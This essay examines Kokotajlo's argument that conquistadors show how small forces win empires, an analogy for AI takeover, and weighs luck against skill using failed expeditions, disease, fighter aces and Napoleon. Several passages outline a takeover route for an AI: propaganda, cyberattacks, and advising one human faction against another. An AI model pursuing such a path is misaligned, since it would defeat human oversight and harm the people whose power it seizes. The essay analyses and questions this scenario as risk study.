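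Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese soldiers and more support from home. He wanted the ports that controlled Indian Ocean trade, not whole empires. Neither plague nor civil war helped him, and in several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo says Albuquerque had taken these ports by 1513, which is too early. He took Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511, but secured Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, only in 1515. He never took Aden, which guards the route into the Red Sea, so merchants could still send spices to Egypt that way.

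### Modest advantages

Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can occasionally conquer a large part of the world quickly, even if it starts with a tiny share of the resources, knows little about the place and is distracted by infighting. He thinks the conquerors had only slightly better technology and "strategic and diplomatic cunning" than their enemies. Better software for drones, cyberattacks, intelligence and propaganda could therefore be enough for an AI, without miraculous weapons, and it might start by advising one human faction against another. This is the possibility version of the argument, because he claims only that such conquests are occasionally possible.

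Kokotajlo's talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, given four months later, describes how a conqueror persuades people to obey him by looking like a safer choice than the other claimants to the throne and by beating those rivals one at a time. Each victory brings allies for the next battle. Neither Cortés nor Pizarro had to defeat a whole empire's army with only the men he had landed with.

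Kokotajlo argues that technology alone cannot explain the conquests. He imagines that Cortés gave all his equipment to 500 local warriors, trained them and left. He doubts that they would have taken over Mexico, even though they knew it far better than Cortés did. He thinks they would have lacked the conquerors' cunning, which he attributes to experience. The Portuguese had been seizing ports and building forts around Africa for about a century, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

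The evidence for cunning is weaker than the evidence for technology, because Kokotajlo infers cunning mostly from the victories. He writes that the conquistadors knew which outrages local people would tolerate. But if Atahualpa's army had attacked after the ambush, historians would probably cite the ambush as an example of recklessness.

Kokotajlo later tested his explanation. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he published predictions before reading a 1,400-page nineteenth-century history of the conquests of Mexico and Peru, and then scored them. He gave a 65% chance that the Aztecs had some disadvantage in diplomatic cunning, and scored that prediction as unclear. His predictions about experience did better. Pizarro had interviewed Cortés before setting out, and the Incas knew nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs.

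The claim that the conquerors' technology was only modestly better is also disputed. Kokotajlo points out that Spanish guns took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards swapped their steel armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. But horses, steel blades and pikes were ancient in Europe and Asia and entirely new in the Americas, so a Roman legion would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the Atlantic. After his reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses first in importance and guns fourth. He also thought that the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan may have been necessary for victory. If the gap in equipment was that wide, the American cases are stronger evidence about superior weapons than about superior minds.

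### The missing failures

Kokotajlo expected the charge of cherry-picking. He replies that one great conqueror may be gifted or lucky, but three from the same small region in one generation, followed by dozens of lesser ones, can hardly be a coincidence. He adds that there were few failures to leave out, because the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and there was no other Indian Ocean where the Portuguese could have failed. He also predicted from the first two cases that there would be others like them, and after twenty minutes of searching he found Albuquerque, whom he had not heard of before the morning he began writing. The prediction deserves some credit, but he was searching for successful conquerors, so the search could not have found those who failed.

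After the talk, someone asked Kokotajlo about conquistadors who failed. He guessed that six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved. Several expeditions failed in other ways, and some were larger than Pizarro's. The figures below are approximate.

| Expedition | European force | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque, Aden, 1513 | over 1,000 | The scaling ladders broke and he withdrew |
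| Hernández de Córdoba, Yucatán, 1517 | 110 | Maya warriors killed about half of the men |
| Montejo, Yucatán, 1527–35 | a few hundred | He gave up two campaigns; his son took part of the peninsula in the 1540s |
| Narváez, Florida, 1528 | 300 on land | Four survivors reached Mexico City in 1536 |
| Alvarado, Quito, 1534 | 500 | Many died crossing the Andes, and he sold his army to a rival Spaniard |
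| De Soto, south-eastern North America, 1539–43 | 600 | He died, and about half of his men reached Mexico with nothing |

Historians have recently paid more attention to such episodes. The review essay *Extending Conquest History* covers books on Alvarado's march, the Mapuche of Chile, who resisted Spanish enslavement for much of the seventeenth century, and a failed colony in Venezuela under the Welsers, a German banking family.

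Some of the men in the table had succeeded elsewhere. Alvarado had been one of Cortés's chief lieutenants, and de Soto had been with Pizarro at the capture of Atahualpa. In North America de Soto tried the same method and seized one chief after another, but none of them ruled an empire that he could take over. His experience and equipment were at least as good as they had been in Peru, but he was attacking a different kind of society.

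Counted separately, three of Albuquerque's seven attacks gave Portugal lasting possession of a port. He attacked Hormuz in 1507 but had to abandon it after several of his captains deserted. In 1510 the defenders of Calicut drove him back to his ships. He took Goa that spring, lost it within months and retook it in November. He then took Malacca, was driven back at Aden, and returned to take Hormuz. That is still an impressive record for a force of about a thousand, but like Lenin's success, it depended on his being able to survive failures and try again.

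A fair denominator would include every expedition that met a test its members could have checked on the day they left. One such test is whether at least 100 armed Europeans set out between 1500 and 1550 to subdue land or a port that their king did not already hold. Success also needs a definition fixed in advance, such as still holding the place ten years later. Pizarro would then count three times, since he turned back from two earlier voyages. The list would also gain successes, such as Jiménez de Quesada's conquest of the Muisca in what is now Colombia. The success rate might be respectable, but it would be well below the three out of three that a reader takes away from the essay.

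Kokotajlo could object that an expedition that never found an empire doesn't test whether a few hundred men can overthrow one. He has a point on that narrower question, and both expeditions that found empires in the Americas overthrew them. But those empires were the most centralised states on the continent, which may have made them easier to take. The University of Warwick's *HI115 W5 lecture notes* list centralised indigenous government among the standard explanations for Spanish success, alongside technology, disease and internal division. Whoever held the Inca emperor could give orders to his empire. The Maya had no such ruler, and the Spaniards needed about twenty years to gain a lasting hold on even part of Yucatán. An empire's population is therefore a poor measure of how hard it was to conquer.

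### Why the conquests cluster

Kokotajlo is right that three such conquests in one generation need an explanation. Suppose there were twelve serious expeditions, each with an independent 1% chance of spectacular success. The chance of three or more successes would be about 1 in 5,000. If each expedition had a 20% chance, the chance of three or more would be 44%. The cluster is therefore good evidence that an Iberian expedition at that time had a far better than 1% chance of spectacular success.

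This rules out a series of unrelated flukes, but the conquerors could still have shared the same luck. Smallpox struck both Mexico and Peru because both populations had been cut off from the diseases of Europe and Asia. The Spanish didn't plan this, and it helped every expedition that arrived in the right decades. The conquests weren't independent either. Pizarro had studied Cortés, so their two wins by the same method against similar states are weaker evidence than two separate discoveries would be.

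The cluster is also evidence against explaining the conquests by individual genius. If only one man in a thousand had a conqueror's gifts, fifty expedition leaders picked without regard to talent would have about a 5% chance of including one, and the explanation needs three to cover Kokotajlo's cases. Expedition leaders were not picked at random, but Aztec and Ottoman commanders weren't either. Kokotajlo himself says that the conquistadors can't all have been exceptional commanders, because that would put too much innate talent in one small region at one time.

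His best defence against the selection-effect objection therefore gives up the part of the story that the argument from exceptional people depends on. The Spaniards and Portuguese both had ships, steel, horses, a legal and financial system for private conquest, and decades of practice at first contact with strangers. Other people had built all of this institutional context. Kokotajlo later suggested Japan in the 1850s as a contrast. Japan was far behind the United States in technology, but its government had followed events abroad through Dutch traders and knew that Commodore Perry's fleet was coming. Its real ruler stayed well away from the Americans, and Japan kept its independence. Kokotajlo does not put much weight on this example, but it fits an explanation based on information better than one based on intelligence.

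No AI system will have experience of taking over the world, so Kokotajlo suggests that "perhaps an intelligence advantage would give it the same benefits as an experience advantage". That may be true, since a clever system could learn a lot from books about earlier conquests. But the conquistadors provide no evidence for it, because by his own account their advantage wasn't intelligence.

Individual ability may still explain why one Spaniard succeeded where another failed. In 1520 Pánfilo de Narváez, who later led the disastrous expedition to Florida, brought a force to arrest Cortés. Both sides had Spanish weapons, and Cortés won with well under half as many men, having left 200 of his own behind to guard Montezuma. This is the closest case here to a test of generalship with equal technology, and it supports the usual view of Cortés. However, he had also shrewdly bribed some of Narváez's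 men beforehand, which he could do only because he had Aztec gold. It was also a single fight, and we know about it because Cortés went on to take Mexico.

### The dispute over disease

The most persistent critic of the essay was Matthew Barnett, who writes on AI forecasting. He argued that disease was the main cause of the American conquests and that technology and strategy mattered relatively little. Smallpox killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, which set off the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. In Africa, where people had immunity to the same diseases, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century. In the Indian Ocean they took ports and left the large states alone. Barnett thought the lesson for AI was about engineered pandemics.

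Kokotajlo replied that even if disease had cut the strength of the American empires by 90%, a force that seemed to beat an opponent 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size, which he found astonishing. He added that disease did not help Albuquerque, and that smallpox reached Tenochtitlan only after Cortés had entered the city and won over the Tlaxcalans. Smallpox also killed many of Cortés's allies. Barnett did not accept that power falls in proportion to population. He argued that a society that loses most of its people and its chain of command can't organise a defence, so a 90% loss of population might mean a loss of power of 99.9% or more.

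The two men largely agreed about what had happened. They disagreed about how quickly a state loses the ability to act together as its people die, and neither had data on that. Kokotajlo later recalled that the immediate death toll was closer to 50% than 90%, which supports his side. He also pointed to the Black Death, which killed a comparable share of Europeans without, as far as he knew, letting small bands of adventurers take over kingdoms. Neither man checked that comparison as thoroughly as historians could.

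Kokotajlo initially qualified his conclusion with "In times of chaos & disruption, at least", and credited Barnett and another reader for the caveat. He withdrew it in a later note, saying that after "three giant history books" he had decided his original claims were correct. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors*, he put Cortés's chances without the epidemic at definitely more than 10% and possibly more than 50%, mainly because Cortés had already ruled Mexico through Montezuma for several months before smallpox arrived.

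That reason depends on the reliability of its sources. The history he had read for his predictions was by William Prescott, a Harvard-trained historian of the 1840s. Dyck (2024), in *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, describes newer work that no longer treats the conquistadors as a small band of adventurers under great men. Some historians now deny that Cortés ever ruled through Montezuma.

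### Native allies and Spanish letters

Matthew Restall, a historian at Pennsylvania State University, is the best-known of these revisionists. In Publishers Weekly's *Questioning the Conquest* (2017), he said that many of the supposed facts he checked about the meeting of Cortés and Montezuma were false, and that Spaniards had invented or spread them 500 years ago.

Conquistadors had a financial motive to promote themselves, because those who wanted rewards from the Crown sent in a *probanza de mérito*, or proof of merit. *Debunking Columbus*, an essay on Restall's work, explains that these reports encouraged self-promotion and left out what others had contributed, especially Africans and native allies. Cortés's letters to Charles V belong to the same genre, and much of his reputation rests on them. A biographer who admires a general's cunning may be misled by hindsight, and in Cortés's case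 the biographer is also relying on evidence that Cortés wrote himself.

Restall credits native peoples with most of the fighting and many of the decisions. In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), he argues that they saw the events as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary role. The Kirkus Reviews profile *Matthew Restall* describes the schoolbook version, in which Cortés overcame an army of tens of thousands with a handful of men. But even by Kokotajlo's figures, the two armies at the final siege were roughly equal in size, and the Spaniards made up only about 1% of their own side. The famous ratio of 500 men to an empire of millions therefore compares the wrong groups, because the coalition that included Cortés was not badly outnumbered at that siege and may have been the larger army.

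Local allies also mattered in Peru. When Manco Inca besieged Cuzco in 1536, the Spaniards in the city began with fewer than 1,000 Andean allies, but later had more than 4,000 as two of Manco's brothers and other nobles changed sides. Without these allies, Pizarro's forces would probably have been wiped out.

A brilliant diplomat could have recruited all those allies, so their numbers alone don't show who was in charge. Cañizares-Esguerra's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2019) sets out Restall's case that Cortés wasn't leading them. In this account, the Tlaxcalans chose the route to Tenochtitlan, including a puzzling detour to Cholula. The massacre there, which Cortés described to the king as his preventive strike, was a Tlaxcalan reprisal against a city that had deserted their alliance for the Aztecs. Montezuma let the Spaniards in as curiosities for his collections, kept them near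 his zoo and was never their prisoner. Among the Spaniards, a group of captains made the key decisions. The final siege was a war between native factions, in which noble families of Texcoco formed a new alliance with Tlaxcala.

Restall also notes that Cortés took part in the conquest of Cuba as a follower before 1519, and that the expeditions he led to Honduras and California after Mexico showed mainly incompetence. His record was ordinary before and after the one extraordinary result he was picked for, as regression to the mean predicts. However, Honduras and California had no city like Tenochtitlan to conquer, so the later expeditions did not repeat the same test.

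Other readers think Restall goes too far. HistoryNet's review of *When Montezuma Met Cortés* says Cortés is left with a single distinction, having survived, and wryly adds a second, his successful self-promotion. A reviewer of *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* accepts that the letters are puffery but thinks Restall is "trying too hard" when he finds nothing special in what Cortés did. The New York Review of Books describes the Spaniards as one small faction among many behind the Tlaxcalans, but still calls the Spaniards ultimately the most politically astute. The Tlaxcalans had numbers and local knowledge, yet Spain ended up with the country. Skill may partly explain that, but it was also because more Spaniards kept arriving while epidemics kept killing Indigenous people.

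One reader of Kokotajlo's predictions denied that the Spaniards had conquered Mexico and Peru in the 1520s and 1530s, since they controlled most of the population only much later. Kokotajlo replied persuasively that what matters is when the invaded people lose their last realistic chance to throw the invaders out, even if the worst consequences take another century. He worries about a similar point of no return with AI. But by that measure the conquests took longer than two years, because Manco Inca came close to retaking Cuzco four years after the ambush.

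### Possibility, frequency and slope

Barnett said he completely agreed with Kokotajlo if the claim was that small groups with little military advantage can take over large areas, but disagreed if it was that small advantages are often enough by themselves. Historians' revisions of the story do not undermine the first claim. Even in Restall's version, a few hundred foreigners arrived in a country of millions, joined one side in its wars and belonged to the ruling power a few years later. This is evidence against the view that an AI must outmatch all of humanity before it becomes dangerous, since the Spaniards did not have to outmatch all of Mexico.

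Three successes can't show that such expeditions often succeeded, because the success rate depends on how many were attempted. It would be 50% with 6 attempts but only 10% with 30. Even an exact rate for Iberian expeditions would apply only to invaders with horses and steel, facing divided empires with no immunity to smallpox. It is hard to say which of these conditions would have a parallel for an AI system.

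The cases offer even less evidence about the slope. No one measured the ability of Cortés, Pizarro or Albuquerque apart from their victories, and the invaders differed from the invaded in too many ways for a comparison to isolate ability. The size of a conquest is also a misleading guide to the conqueror's ability. A participant in the discussion of Kokotajlo's talk compared conquerors with billionaires, who are not a million times cleverer or harder-working than other people but were good enough to stay on top of a business that could grow as large as the world economy. In a world 1,000 times bigger, they would probably be about 1,000 times richer. Similarly, Pizarro gained a larger empire than Cortés with a third of the men because the Inca empire was larger, not because he was the better general.

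## Combat records of fighter pilots, generals and Napoleon

Cortés and Pizarro each conquered one empire, and one success does not show how often someone that talented would succeed. Fighter pilots and generals fight more often, and armies keep records of the results. With enough battles, researchers can calculate how long a run of victories luck alone would produce, and look for what explains a longer one.

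### Five battles in a row

In a well-known story from the Second World War, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked General Leslie Groves, who ran the American atomic bomb project, how many generals were great. Groves said about three in every hundred, and that a great general was one who had won five major battles in a row. Fermi replied that the opposing forces in most theatres were roughly equal, so a general had a 1 in 2 chance of winning one battle and a 1 in 32 chance, or about three in a hundred, of winning five in a row. In *Is the Result Due to Mathematical Probability or Individual Merit?*, Hunter reprints a version from the military historian John Keegan, who introduced it with "there is a story that", so the conversation may be partly legend.

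Fermi's arithmetic is right, but Groves's figures would also fit an army in which generals differ a good deal in skill. If half of all generals won 60% of their battles and the other half won 40%, 4.4% would win five in a row. Groves's 3% was a guess made in conversation, too rough to distinguish from 4.4%. In this example, 88% of the "great" generals would come from the better half, so Groves's rule would identify good generals fairly well. Fermi also assumed that every general had fought five battles. Most never do, so if 3% of all generals really had won five in a row, that would be hard to explain by luck.

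The assumption of equal forces matters even more. If an army is good enough to win three out of four battles under any competent commander, 24% of its generals will win their first five. Those generals would count as great under Groves's rule, even though they won because of the army's strength.

### German aces of the First World War

Air combat provides many more records. An ace is a pilot with at least five victories, and the highest scorer of the First World War, Manfred von Richthofen, had 80. *Theory of aces*, by Simkin and Roychowdhury, argues that the top aces owed their scores mostly to luck, even though a score of 80 seems to prove extraordinary skill. At even odds, the chance of winning 80 fights in a row is about 1 in 10²⁴.

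The study used published lists of 2,894 German fighter pilots, who had 6,759 credited victories between them. It counted a pilot as defeated if he died in action, died of his wounds or became a prisoner. Only 810 pilots were defeated, about one for every eight victories. Several things could explain the gap. Some pilots received credit for shared victories, and German fighters often attacked aircraft with weaker guns. The Germans also fought mostly behind their own lines, so a German pilot who made a forced landing could fly again, while an Allied pilot who did so became a prisoner.

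These totals give an average risk of defeat of 10.7% per fight, counting only fights that ended in a credited victory or a defeat. If every pilot had faced that risk, each would have had about a 1 in 8,500 chance of winning 80 fights in a row. With 2,894 pilots, the chance that at least one would do so is 29%. Richthofen's 80 victories are therefore not surprising even if all pilots were equally good.

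However, the records show that they were not equally good, or did not stay so. The risk of defeat fell from 25% in a pilot's first fight to 7% in his fifth, and levelled off at around 3% after about ten fights. Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that each pilot has a fixed risk of defeat, r, which reflects his skill. The weaker pilots drop out early, so the survivors are better on average. If p(r) describes how this risk varies among all pilots, then among those who have survived n fights it varies in proportion to

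(1 − r)ⁿ × p(r)

A pilot with a 25% risk of defeat in each fight has a 6% chance of surviving ten fights, while a pilot with a 3% risk has a 74% chance. Simkin and Roychowdhury searched for the distribution of risk among pilots, p(r), that best explained all their victories and defeats, favouring smooth distributions over jagged ones. They could then estimate any pilot's risk by combining p(r) with his own record. Richthofen won 80 fights and lost the next one, and his most likely risk was 2.5%. About 27% of the pilots had a risk that low or lower, so he was probably in the top quarter or so for skill, but his record doesn't show that he was higher.

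Simkin and Roychowdhury had earlier found that a pilot's fame, measured by Google hits, grows exponentially with his number of victories. People looking for an example of a brilliant pilot therefore find Richthofen long before they find the hundreds of others who may have been as good.

### What the aces model leaves out

Skill has an enormous effect in this model, even though the model places the pilot with 80 wins only in the top quarter for skill. A pilot with a 2.5% risk of losing each fight has a 13% chance of winning 80 in a row, while a pilot with a 25% risk has a chance of about 1 in 10 billion. Skill determined which pilots had a real chance of reaching 80, and luck helped determine which of them did. The study corrects the first of the two mistakes people make about winners, overestimating their ability, but it doesn't support the view that greater ability hardly improves results.

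The model's main weakness is that it treats opportunities to fight as something that happens to a pilot, when finding enemy aircraft and getting into position to shoot is a large part of his skill. By the model's estimate, about 780 pilots were in Richthofen's class or better. If they had all kept fighting until they lost, about 100 would have reached 80 victories, but only Richthofen did. The others had far fewer recorded fights, because some joined late in the war and others did not look for combat. More than 800 German fighter pilots never won a victory and were never wounded or shot down. The model counts such a pilot as having had no fights, even if he patrolled for a year.

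Another problem is that pilots improve with experience, which would also make their risk of defeat fall from fight to fight. Simkin and Roychowdhury accept that nobody can use these data to separate the effect of learning from that of inborn differences in skill. They point out that any learning would mean the inborn differences are even smaller. That is correct, but the argument from exceptional people doesn't require skill to be inborn, so differences in learned skill count too.

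The estimate for Richthofen also depends heavily on the other pilots. His own record of one defeat in 81 fights implies a risk of defeat of about 1.2% per fight. The model raises this to 2.5% because most pilots were worse, which is a sensible allowance for regression to the mean. But only 12 pilots reached 40 victories, so the data provide little evidence about how many had a risk of 1% rather than 2.5%. The scores themselves are also somewhat doubtful. When two pilots claimed the same aircraft, the one with the higher rank or score sometimes got the credit, although Simkin and Roychowdhury found no evidence that this was common.

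The overall pattern of scores cannot show that luck was responsible either, because large differences in skill can also produce it. *Chess players' fame versus their merit* (2015) compares the pilots with chess players, whose ratings come from many games and measure skill much more directly. The paper calculates how many games each player would win before his first defeat. The results follow the same pattern as the pilots' scores, except that long runs are rarer. The paper attributes this difference to its assumption that titled players played one another, whereas aces did not always fight aces. Weak opponents make long winning runs easier, which matters for generals as well.

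### Napoleon's 43 battles

*Napoleon was the Best General Ever, and the Math Proves it* (Arsht, 2017) ranks generals with wins above replacement, a baseball statistic that estimates how many more games a team won with a given player than it would have won with an ordinary substitute. Arsht collected 3,580 battles and 6,619 generals from Wikipedia and used the sizes of the two armies to estimate an average general's chance of winning each battle. If that chance was 40%, a general gains 0.6 for winning and loses 0.4 for losing. Napoleon, with 38 wins in 43 battles, came first by a wide margin.

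Some of that margin comes from the method. Wikipedia covers some wars far better than others, and its figures for ancient armies often come from the winners' own claims. Arsht also adds up the scores instead of averaging them, which favors generals who fought often. At even odds, a general who wins all nine of his battles scores 4.5, while one who wins 30 out of 50 scores 5. Alexander the Great never lost a major battle, but he fought too few to get near Napoleon's total.

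The records are also selective, because generals who win tend to keep their commands. A government may dismiss a general who loses his first two battles and give another army to one who wins his first two by luck. Long careers therefore tend to begin with good luck. Napoleon is a partial exception after 1799, when he was head of state and no superior could dismiss him for losing.

The most serious flaw is that Arsht's model accounts for how many soldiers a general had but not how good they were. Hickman, in *Engagement-level preponderance and casualties*, analysed two sets of engagements (945 and 823) between France and its enemies from 1792 to 1815, and found that having more men was associated with winning. Better training, officers and staff might also help an army win, and Arsht's ranking credits all of these to the general.

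A simple test shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the battles were independent and that any competent commander of Napoleon's army would have had the same chance p of winning each one. The chance of at least 38 wins in 43 is then

P = Σ C(43, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁴³⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs from k = 38 to k = 43, and C(43, k) is the number of ways to choose k battles out of 43.

| Chance of winning each battle | Chance of 38 or more wins | Expected wins | Napoleon's wins above that |
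|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 8 million | 21.5 | 16.5 |
| 60% | 1 in 22,000 | 25.8 | 12.2 |
| 70% | 0.4% | 30.1 | 7.9 |
| 75% | 2.6% | 32.3 | 5.8 |
| 80% | 11% | 34.4 | 3.6 |

Fermi's explanation clearly fails for Napoleon. Even if all 6,619 generals had fought 43 battles at even odds, the chance that any of them would have won 38, as Napoleon did, is less than 1 in 1,000. But if his army gave any competent commander a 75% chance of winning each battle, his record is only moderately surprising. Among twenty such commanders with 43 battles each, the chance that at least one would do as well is 41%. If the chance of winning each battle were 80%, one commander in nine would match Napoleon.

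The battles weren't fully independent, since a beaten army is easier to beat again a week later, so several victories in one campaign are weaker evidence than the same number in separate wars. The count of 38 wins in 43 battles is also uncertain. It allows for only five defeats, but Napoleon lost seven times: at Caldiero in 1796, Aspern-Essling in 1809, Leipzig in 1813, La Rothière, Laon and Arcis-sur-Aube in 1814, and Waterloo in 1815. If he won 36 instead, a general with a 75% chance of winning each battle would do at least that well 12% of the time, rather than 2.6%. Both corrections make luck more plausible, but the quality of the army matters more than either.

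### What the Revolution supplied

Napoleon inherited a large army. Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog, gives the French about 800,000 effective soldiers in 1794, against at most 460,000 for the enemy coalition. The difference came from the *levée en masse* of 1793, a mass call-up that the older monarchies thought too disruptive to copy. According to EBSCO, the French suffered early defeats but were winning by late 1793. They had won some victories even before the call-up, without Napoleon in command. Napoleon & Empire's *Terrestrial fights before 1805* lists the French loss of Verdun in September 1792, their victory at Valmy that month and their recapture of Verdun in October.

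The Revolution also changed who could lead. Forrest argues in *Napoleon* that Napoleon owed his rise entirely to the Revolution, because the old order kept commoners out of the officer corps and would have severely limited his career. Lazare Hoche, who started work as a stable boy, went from corporal to general in four years. Michel Ney, a cooper's son, was a general by 1796. Napoleon came from the minor Corsican nobility and became an artillery officer in 1785, but under the old order he could hardly have expected to be a general at 24.

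The French army promoted officers by merit, which makes it harder to separate its institutional advantages from individual ability. Part of the army's advantage was the ability of the officers this system selected. The system also meant that Napoleon's rivals for high command were unusually good.

The only measure of Napoleon's ability from before his success is the artillery examination of 1785, in which he came 42nd of the 58 candidates who passed. However, he was 16 and had finished in one year a course that usually took two or more, and the examination tested mathematics rather than command.

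The third thing Napoleon inherited was a way of organising armies. The Revolutionary armies had made the division a permanent unit, with two brigades of infantry, some cavalry and an artillery battery. Weapons and Warfare explains that a division could therefore march on its own road and hold out in battle until others arrived. An army spread out this way moves faster and finds more food. Napoleon grouped the divisions into corps, which were in effect small armies, but otherwise made no fundamental change to organisation or tactics until 1808.

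In *Napoleon as a General*, Riley (2018), a retired British lieutenant-general, thinks this organisation explains why Napoleon could take such risks. He still finds it surprising that Napoleon "got away with it for so long". Napoleon had only a few basic manoeuvres, and an army that marches in separate parts risks having to fight before it can unite. At Marengo in 1800 he was close to defeat until General Desaix arrived, and at Eylau in 1807 he needed Ney's help. Riley writes that "Napoleon did not have to be faultless", only better than his opponents, who for most of his career were poor generals or coalitions with a divided command.

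### French armies under other generals

If the army was the main reason for Napoleon's victories, other French generals should also have won most of their battles. Many of them did win important ones. France won the wars of 1792 to 1802 (Mark, *French Revolutionary Wars*), and Napoleon led only some of the campaigns. Jean-Baptiste Jourdan's victory at Fleurus in 1794 opened Belgium to the French, and Charles Pichegru overran the Dutch Republic the following winter. Both successes came before Napoleon first commanded an army, in 1796.

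*The myth of 21 battles*, a forum post that lists about 30 battles between 1796 and 1800, shows how much generals other than Napoleon contributed later in that period. For 1800, it lists victories by Jean Victor Moreau at Stockach, Möskirch and Hohenlinden, and by Napoleon at Marengo. Hohenlinden did at least as much as Marengo to force Austria out of the war.

Other French generals lost far more often than Napoleon did. The clearest comparison is northern Italy, where Napoleon beat a series of Austrian armies in 1796 and 1797. In 1799, while he was in Egypt, four French commanders lost at Magnano, Cassano, the Trebbia and Novi, and France lost almost everything he had won there. By a rough count of the better-known battles from 1796 to 1800, the other French generals won about as many as they lost. So in those years, leading a French army was not enough to give any competent commander a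 75% or 80% chance of winning.

But the opponents also differed. In 1799 the French faced the Russian general Alexander Suvorov, who may have been the best in Europe, while the main Austrian commanders Napoleon beat in Italy were in their sixties and seventies. A fair test would randomly assign different commanders to the same army against the same enemy. The records of captains in the American Civil War come closer to that than Napoleon's do.

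By 1805 the French army was much better, and commanders other than Napoleon could achieve remarkable results with it. On the day Napoleon defeated part of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, Marshal Louis-Nicolas Davout defeated the main Prussian force at Auerstedt with a single corps that had fewer than half as many men.

Spain seems to support the opposite view. Napoleon took Madrid within weeks of arriving in late 1808 and left early in 1809. Riley writes that Napoleon's subordinates there were "roundly and regularly thrashed". Jourdan, who had won at Fleurus, was one of the losing commanders at Vitoria in 1813. But the French in Spain faced Wellington, widespread guerrilla attacks and long supply lines, while their own marshals quarrelled over who was in charge. The French often beat regular Spanish armies, as Marshal Soult did at Ocaña in 1809. Napoleon never fought Wellington in Spain,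 so nobody knows whether he would have done much better.

### The marshals in Germany in 1813

The campaign of autumn 1813 comes closer to a controlled comparison, because Napoleon and his marshals fought in the same country, in the same weeks and with similar troops. Napoleon won at Dresden on 26 and 27 August. Three of his marshals lost battles without him within two weeks of 26 August. *Failure in Independent Tactical Command*, a study by Keefe, an American army major, examines all three defeats.

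| Battle | French commander | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Gross Beeren, 23 August | Oudinot | Bernadotte |
| Katzbach, 26 August | Macdonald | Blücher |
| Dennewitz, 6 September | Ney | Bernadotte |

Keefe thinks Napoleon's marshals failed mainly because they couldn't control an army made up of several corps. Napoleon had a large staff and trusted aides who rode out and reported what was happening. Ney had two or three staff officers when he took over his army, and Oudinot tried to run both an army and his own corps with one staff. Keefe doesn't think the marshals lacked talent, since each had fought successfully for 22 years. He also rejects the complaint that Napoleon gave them too little guidance, since Napoleon sent them 76 letters of instruction directly and another 78 through his chief of staff between 1 August and 5 September.

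Late in the afternoon at Dennewitz, Ney had about 62,000 men on the field against 45,000 Allied troops. His left wing was in a position to win, but he was fighting sword in hand on the right and could not see this. He ordered Oudinot's corps to leave the left and join him. Oudinot obeyed, although the general beside him begged him to leave at least one division behind. Allied reinforcements then arrived, and the French retreat became a rout. Ney lost over 22,000 men, more than twice as many as the Allies.

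A better staff might have told Ney about his left wing, but a better army commander would probably have stayed where reports could reach him. Keefe rejects lack of talent as the main cause, yet he writes that the marshals failed to make the "intellectual leap" from leading a corps to leading an army, so his explanation still includes a kind of ability. Napoleon could make that leap, but he also kept the best staff for himself. Riley adds that Napoleon founded no staff college and wanted subordinates who simply obeyed. If so, the marshals did badly without him partly because he had never prepared them.

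The comparison is also unfair to the marshals in that Napoleon's own decisions put them at a disadvantage. In *From Berlin to Leipzig*, Leggiere (2003) criticises him for sending weak forces under ineffective commanders to capture Berlin instead of concentrating on the main enemy army. Napoleon gave Oudinot a bad plan and poor odds, with about 67,000 men against some 120,000.

The Allies also chose whom to fight. Under their Trachenberg Plan, any Allied army that met Napoleon in person would retreat, while the others attacked his marshals and supply lines. The plan is strong evidence of how highly his enemies rated him, since they risked their armies on that judgement. But it also distorts the record, because the Allies attacked the marshals when they thought they could win and avoided Napoleon when they could. Some of the gap between his results and his marshals' results in 1813 therefore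 comes from his reputation.

Wellington said that Napoleon's presence in the field equalled 40,000 men, though he later called this a loose way of talking. He attributed Napoleon's advantage partly to his being sovereign as well as commander, in a country organised for war. Napoleon could order a marshal to help him and expect obedience, which another marshal could not do.

### After his opponents reformed

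Napoleon's results got worse as the gap between his army and his opponents' armies narrowed. Six of the seven defeats listed earlier came after 1808. According to Riley, nearly every victory after Jena was matched by a disaster or a narrow escape. Napoleon won at Friedland in 1807 after a terrible winter battle at Eylau, and at Wagram in 1809 after Aspern-Essling.

Napoleon's enemies had learned from him. In 1806 Prussia lost 165,000 men in little more than a month. By August 1813 it had doubled its army by calling up more than 120,000 militiamen, and it had allies who agreed on a common plan. After the battle of Lützen that spring, he said of the Prussians, "These animals have learned something." Meanwhile, his own army was declining. Riley estimates that it lost 30 or 40% of its men in each campaign, and after the invasion of Russia Napoleon could no longer rely on part of his army to hold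 off an enemy until the rest arrived.

Napoleon had far more experience by the time his results declined, though perhaps less energy, so the decline suggests that his early armies deserve much of the credit for his early victories. But he sometimes won without a good army. In February 1814, with a small force that included many raw conscripts, he beat parts of Blücher's larger army four times in five days. In August 1813 he had about 422,000 men in the field against 530,000, and the historian Leggiere judges that his superior generalship was more than enough to make up the difference, though Napoleon lost the campaign.

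The comparisons suggest that an ordinary competent commander would have had less than an 80% chance of winning each battle. French generals won only about half of their battles in the late 1790s, did much better around 1806 and were losing regularly by 1813. A reasonable guess is an average of 60 to 70% over Napoleon's whole career. On that assumption, his record would be very unlikely without unusual skill, and he won about 8 to 12 more battles than a competent substitute would have, compared with 16.5 more if the odds were even. About a quarter to a half of those 16.5 wins would therefore be due to the army rather than to him, before any allowance for luck.

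### Battles and wars

Cathal Nolan, a military historian at Boston University, thinks even this gives generals too much importance. In *Do Generals Matter?* (2019), he accepts that a superior general may win a battle or a campaign, but argues that endurance decides major wars between modern states, and that more wars are won "by grinding rather than by genius". In his account, the winning side absorbs its early defeats, finds allies, mobilises its economy and wears the enemy down. Hannibal won at Cannae, Napoleon at Austerlitz and Hitler at Kiev, but all three lost their wars.

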